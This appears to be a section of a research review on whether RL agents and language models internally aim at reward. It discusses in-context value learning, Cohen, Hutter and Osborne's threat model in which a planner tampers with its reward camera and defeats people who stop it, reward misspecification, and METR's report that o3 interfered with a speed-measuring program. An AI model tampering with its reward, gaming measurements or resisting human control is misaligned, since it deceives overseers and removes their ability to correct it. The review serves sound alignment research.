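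Like the recurrent network in Gwern's lever example, other networks with fixed weights can respond to a new reward if their input includes past rewards. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a transformer, designed by Wang and colleagues, that does this layer by layer. For each past step i, its input contains a description φ_i of the state, a description of the next state, and the reward. Each layer then improves a simple value estimate w·φ by changing w:

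w ← w + Σ_i (R_{i+1} + γ w·φ_{i+1} − w·φ_i) φ_i

The expression in brackets is the reward-prediction error, the one-step version of the gap used to adjust the weights in actor-critic training. Here w is part of the activations, so the value estimate can change while the weights stay fixed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for this computation in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text. In their game, Llama chose left or right twice per round and received a reward only after the second choice. The prompt listed the earlier choices and rewards. Llama often learned the best sequence, and a model of learning that counts future rewards predicted its choices better than one that counts only immediate rewards.

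The researchers then broke Llama's activations into features and compared these with the prediction errors of the fitted learning model. The best-matching feature, in block 34 of 80, had a correlation of 0.58. Switching off this one feature made Llama play worse and less like the learning model. Forcing it to a strongly negative value also weakened the match between later activations and value estimates.

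In a second task, Llama had to predict the moves of another agent that was learning to cross a grid. Llama did better when the prompt gave the agent's true rewards rather than random ones. Switching off four features that tracked prediction errors reduced its accuracy, while switching off control features barely reduced it.

This is good evidence that a language model can use rewards in its input to compute something like a value estimate. It is weaker evidence about what Llama aims for, because the prompt for the first game included an instruction to maximise reward. Demircan and colleagues also found similar error signals in a task with no rewards, in which Llama predicted the next stop on a random walk. The features may therefore be part of a more general mechanism for learning to predict what comes next.

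Other networks seem to learn from reward differently. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang, 2025) describes a transformer trained on navigation tasks modelled on rodent experiments. The transformer learned from rewards in its input. It stored intermediate results in its memory and retrieved them when it had to choose, a method that matched neither standard value learning nor standard planning with a model.

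Neither the Sokoban network nor Leela receives reward as an input, so nothing in their inputs would reveal that the developers had changed it.

### Altered rewards and learning during use

A critic learns to use an input that describes the reward only if doing so reduces its error in training. Suppose a display in each Sokoban level lists the current rewards, and in 5 per cent of training levels the last push earns nothing. Just before that push, the accurate estimate is 10.9 in ordinary levels and −0.1 in altered ones. Without the display, a critic can do no better than predict the average, 10.35, which is 10.45 too high in every altered level. Training would reduce this error by making the critic use the display. If the altered levels never occurred, the critic could ignore the display and be just as accurate.

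The effect also depends on which reward value the training update uses. Suppose an agent tampers with the device that reports its reward, and the device then shows a higher number. If the update uses that number, the critic learns to give tampering a high value. If the developers detect the tampering and enter a penalty instead, the critic learns to give it a low value, at least in cases like those they caught.

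A critic that keeps learning during use can also catch up with a changed reward, as the one in the button example eventually did.

The Sokoban network and Leela do not meet this condition. Each was trained under one fixed set of rewards and studied with frozen weights.

### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced planner would probably take control of its reward even if it had never done so in training. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

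The agent's past experience fits two hypotheses, that reward depends on the number the box displays or that it depends on the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward is then 1 whatever the box displays, which supports the camera hypothesis. From then on, the plan with the highest expected reward is to keep a 1 in front of the camera and stop anyone from removing it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect this to be catastrophic, because the agent could always use more resources to make its control more secure.

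The argument has six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what it can gain from an experiment.
- It does not start with a strong bias toward the hypothesis that its designers prefer.
- The experiment costs little under either hypothesis.
- An agent with many possible actions can probably find a way to intervene.
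- The agent can defeat people who try to stop it.

Turner's distinction between being trained by reward and aiming at it challenges a premise that comes before all six, namely that the agent already chooses plans by the reward its hypotheses predict. Like the planner in the button example, a planner with a fixed critic could learn that the paper produces reward and still have no reason to use it. The argument is therefore strongest for planners that add up predicted rewards and keep correcting the predictions.

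The assumption about bias is also open to dispute. The two hypotheses fit the training data equally well, so the agent's choice depends on how its network generalises, which is poorly understood in advanced agents. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne name designs that might avoid the problem, such as agents that imitate people, plan over only a short period, or assume the worst when uncertain.

The Sokoban network and Leela are far outside the argument's scope. There is no sign that either network forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and no move in either game affects the program that issues the reward.

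### When reward differs from the designers' aim

A planner that follows reward perfectly may still fail to do what its designers wanted. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that partly pay for useful steps toward a goal as if those steps were goals themselves. They write such a reward, apart from differences in scale and starting point, as

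r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V*

Here r represents what the designers want for its own sake, and V* measures how valuable a state is for getting it later. β measures how much the training reward r̂ mixes the two.

Their example has three states: a waiting state, a means and an end. The numbers below come from one of their illustrations. At each step, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the waiting state. From the means it can stay or go on to the end, and from the end it always returns to the waiting state.

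| | Designers' reward | Training reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waiting state | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 1 |
| End | 20 | 20 |
| Average per step if the agent keeps going round | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Average per step if it stays at the means | −1 | 1 |

A full round takes 102 steps on average, most of them in the waiting state. An agent that maximises the training reward therefore stays at the means forever, which is the worst possible result for the designers. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of mixing, however small, has this effect if the end is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

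Such mixing can come from human feedback. When people compare short clips of behaviour, they often prefer the one they expect to lead to a better future, but common methods assume they judged only what happened in the clip. If each comparison covers a single step from the same state, these methods learn V* (plus a constant) instead of r.

Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there instead of finishing the level.

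The fault here lies in the reward itself, rather than in a critic that differs from it, since the agent on the ladder collects a great deal of its training reward. Sokoban also rewards a means to the goal, giving +1 for each box pushed onto a target, but the −1 for pushing a box off again prevents a similar loop. Chess avoids the problem because it rewards only the result of the game.

### Looking for an evaluation criterion in language models

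Language models sometimes plan the words they will write. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. The models seldom planned far ahead when they completed rhyming couplets.

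A model can plan a word without comparing it with alternatives. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues that gives better evidence of competing plans. Before writing a line to rhyme with "grab it", a Claude model had active features for both "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended the line with "habit". The model therefore had two candidates, much as the Sokoban network can have two routes. The experiment did not identify why the model normally used "rabbit" rather than "habit".

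*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also reports that models retain information about correct continuations they do not use, and this information may play no part in the choice. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates plans that a probe can decode from plans that affect the output, and finds that the latter depend on a model's size and design.

Several studies have looked for value estimates directly. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem, and found that the probes needed less than 1 per cent of a layer's activations. Setting these activations to zero, one layer at a time, cut a model's maths accuracy from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent across four layers. Zeroing randomly chosen activations left it at 74.6 per cent. Xu and colleagues call this evidence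 preliminary, partly because the chosen activations may include unusually large ones, whose removal could damage reasoning regardless of what they represent.

The closest thing to an evaluation criterion is a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations, described in *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026). They found it using 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. The direction separates text before the player has met the rule from text afterward.

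The direction also tracked success on other tasks. Activations along it were higher for correct computer code than for corrupted code, and they dropped just before the model abandoned a line of reasoning in a maths problem. Raising the activations made the model change its approach less often, and lowering them made it do so more often. This resembles a value estimate that helps determine whether the model continues its current line of reasoning.

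Deciding whether to continue is different from choosing between lines. Jiang and colleagues tested choosing in a simpler setting, where the model picked one word from a list. Raising the activations on one option in the prompt did not make the model choose it more often. They infer that the direction reflects the model's confidence in what it is already doing, not how desirable each option is.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) had two language models choose between pairs of tasks. The researchers calculated how strongly each model preferred each task and trained a probe to predict these preferences. They conclude that the probe's direction represents an evaluation of the task. But the options were whole tasks given in a prompt, not lines of play that the model had worked out itself.

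None of these studies has found a score that ranks alternative plans inside a language model. An experimenter could look for one in the rhyming example by searching for activations that determine whether the model chooses "rabbit" or "habit" but don't change how strongly it represents either word. Varying how well each word fits the poem would then help show what the score measures.

Behaviour gives separate evidence. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that when OpenAI's o3 was asked to make code faster, it sometimes interfered with the program that measured the code's speed. A model that plans for reward might do this, but so might one that has learned cheating as a habit or interprets the task as getting a high score.
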